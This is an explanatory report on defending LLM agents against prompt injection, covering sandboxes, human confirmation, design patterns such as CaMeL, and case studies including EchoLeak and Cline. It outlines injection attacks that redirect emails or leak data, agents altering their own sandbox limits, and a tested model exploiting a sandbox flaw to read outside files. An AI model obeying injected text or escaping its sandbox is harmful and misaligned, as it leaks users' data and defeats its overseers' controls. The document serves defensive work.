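A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can't reach other files or servers. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend one for an assistant that writes Python to analyse a database. They see no loss of usefulness, but warn that private data can still leak through the analysis and charts the assistant returns. Data can also leak through any connection the sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that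 allows email, where an assistant compromised by prompt injection can send secrets in a plausible message.

Sandboxes can also fail. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who described cases in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. In other cases, a list of approved commands made the attack easier because it already contained every command the attacker needed. During outside tests of Anthropic's newest model, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, without any prompt injection. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit its own restrictions, and the software that enforces them needs updates like any other software.

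Fogel also discussed Meta's rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. The rule is easy to apply and helps against data theft, but Fogel noted that some attacks need only two of the properties. For example, the shop's assistant can approve a false refund without an outside connection.

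#### Confirmation by a person

An assistant can ask someone to approve each risky action. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this could prevent many attacks with little extra effort, because a user who asked for an email will probably look at the draft anyway. Reviewing the draft by voice on a smartwatch is harder. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display.

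Asking the user to confirm each action works less well when the assistant runs commands on a computer. Most people can't judge a shell command, an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent, and after fifty requests a tired user will approve the next without reading it. The shop should save confirmation for actions that are rare, costly and easy to understand, such as a $600 refund. The confirmation screen should take the order and amount from the database rather than from the assistant's description, which an attacker may have influenced.

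### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developers didn't foresee | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
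| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads | Alter the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Tasks that don't divide this way | Get a wrong answer about their own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Tasks in which the text has to change the plan | Tamper with the values that the reading model returns |
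| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Steps it can't specify in advance | Tamper with the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes the answer | Details of the request that the answer needs | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

One of their case studies is a furniture shop's chatbot, very close to our example. They consider a filter that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, and point out that a customer could get past it by adding another request to a furniture question. The action selector is safer because it compares each message with a list of permitted requests and performs the closest match, but it turns away honest customers with unusual problems.

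How much usefulness an assistant loses to these defences depends heavily on its task. An assistant that writes database queries can keep the results away from the model so that a planted record can't mislead it, but then the model can't detect when a query failed to answer the question. An email assistant loses little by planning its actions before it reads the emails, because it should seldom base those actions on an email's text. These assessments come from reasoning about designs, not from attacks on finished products, so a programming mistake could still undo the protection.

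#### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps two models separate and sets rules about where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an assistant to find a supplier's address in a manual and email the supplier today's list of faulty phones.

1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: open the manual, extract the address, get the list, send the email.
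2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and opens the manual.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the manual and returns an address. The interpreter stores it in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the text.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

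If the manual contains an instruction to delete all orders, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step. A false address is harder to deal with, because the plan would stay the same but the list of phones would go to the attacker. A policy can block sending company data to any address that came from an untrusted document, but it would also block the genuine supplier's address. Somebody has to write such policies and decide how much legitimate work to block.

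CaMeL also trusts the user. That suits an employee's assistant, but in the shop's public chat the customer may be the attacker, so the shop still needs to limit the chat's tools to the customer's own orders.

Because CaMeL checks a policy only when the plan reaches a tool, it can do an hour of work before refusing the last step. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. One of its rules is:

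**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids the plan from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A value calculated from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

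CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that this is hard to guarantee even in restricted Python, because errors can change the order in which code runs and variables can change type.

### Updates, logins and file formats

Ordinary security measures don't need a success rate in the same sense. An update that removes a flaw stops every attempt to exploit it, unless the repair is incomplete, as Langroid's was. Requiring logins on every interface, including internal ones, and using safe model-file formats such as Safetensors work in the same way.

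Updating has its own risk, because the infected Nx and Cline packages were updates. Both were gone within hours, so a company that waited a day before installing routine updates would have missed them. But waiting to fix a publicly known flaw in an exposed server is dangerous, so the shop should install urgent security fixes at once and wait a little before installing other updates.

### One measure for each attack

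The Langflow, Cline, EchoLeak and banking-chatbot cases are well enough documented to ask where a single measure would have broken the path.

| Case | Measure | What it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Make the server reachable only from the company's network | Direct requests from strangers | Attacks by insiders or through an employee's browser |
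| Cline | Use publishing tokens that expire within an hour | Publication with the old token | An intruder who publishes as soon as they have a token |
| EchoLeak | Don't load images in the assistant's answers | Theft without a click | A link that an employee clicks |
| Mandiant's banking chatbot | Keep the chat history on the server | False messages from the "developer" | SQL injection through the exposed endpoint |

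Requiring a login would have stopped some attacks on Langflow, but not the theft of the signing key through the login page's profile pictures. Installing updates would have stopped the intruder who used a year-old flaw. Keeping Langflow on a closed network protects against both the theft and the intrusion, and gives the company more time to install fixes.

Nobody has confirmed whether the thief used the AI agent, but the measure for Cline works either way. The thief seems to have held a token for at least a week before publishing with it. Taking away the agent's shell access would have protected better against the attack Khan demonstrated, because a fooled agent could then have done little more than post a bad reply. Cline needed both measures because it had made two separate mistakes.

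Keeping outside emails out of the prompt would have stopped the EchoLeak attack earlier, but Copilot could then no longer answer questions about messages from customers, which is a much greater loss than doing without images.

The bank needs different measures for the two routes. Keeping the chat history on the server protects the chatbot's instructions, while a login and a prepared statement protect the database. A more resistant model might have ignored the false messages, but it would not have stopped the SQL injection.

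All four measures are changes to ordinary software. The four well-known cases show that a company can often stop an attack on a model without making the model harder to fool, but they can't show that software changes are always enough.

### What to do first

For a typical application like the shop's assistant, the order of measures should depend on how many routes each one blocks, whether it survives repeated attempts, how much money it costs, and how much less useful it makes the application. Some measures also depend on others. For example, a limit on the refund tool gives no protection if a stranger can log in to the server and remove it.

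1. **Secure the server and its passwords.** Close public access to anything customers don't need, require logins, install urgent fixes and load only safe model files. Attackers already exploit these flaws in large numbers, and the repairs take almost nothing away from customers. RAND likewise links many of the highest-impact failures to weak control over who can access a model.
2. **Limit what the model's text can do.** Give the assistant its own credentials, tie its tools to the logged-in customer, check its output before a program uses it, and run any generated code in a sandbox.
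3. **Keep untrusted text from choosing actions.** Start with tools that move money or send data, and choose the least restrictive design that protects them.
4. **Ask a person to confirm the few costly actions that remain.**
5. **Add filters and a more resistant model.** These reduce successful attacks, including false answers that no permission can prevent, but a patient attacker may still get through.

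The last item is worth doing early if it takes little money or time. When two models cost about the same and answer customers equally well, choosing the one that resists injections better may take an afternoon. The order is meant to help the shop allocate limited money and attention, and the shop can change it after testing its own application. For example, items 3 and 4 hardly apply if the assistant has no tools and reads only public product manuals.

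### Models whose judgement is the safeguard

Model robustness comes first, however, when a wrong answer causes the harm directly, because there is no later action to restrict without defeating the system's purpose. A malware scanner that labels a malicious file harmless has failed even if it has no permissions. The same is true of a fraud detector that approves a stolen card, or a car that doesn't recognise a stop sign.

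The surrounding software can still help make the model's judgement robust. Gmail's secret scrambling of files protected its model better than retraining did, and signs were harder to hide from a car that remembered earlier sightings. The shop's photo check is a borderline case. If the shop pays only after an employee has inspected the returned phone, it loses little when the model is fooled. If it refunds customers immediately based on a photo, the model is the safeguard, and the break-even calculation for a robust model applies.

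### Agents that need wide permissions

Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness most when its work requires freedom to act. A coding agent has to read unfamiliar files, run programs and install packages, and its next step often depends on what it has just read, so a fixed plan would rule out much of its work. If a company removes the shell, the internet connection and access to its code, the agent is safe but can't do the job.

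Coding is also where Fable 5.1 resisted the practised attacker least. The company can still avoid the worst combinations by running the agent on a temporary machine with a copy of the code, storing publishing tokens elsewhere, and having a person review the changes before release. An injection might then waste a day's work or plant a subtle flaw that the reviewer misses. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the agent saves and what the software controls, so a team building a small website could reasonably accept a risk that a bank should refuse.
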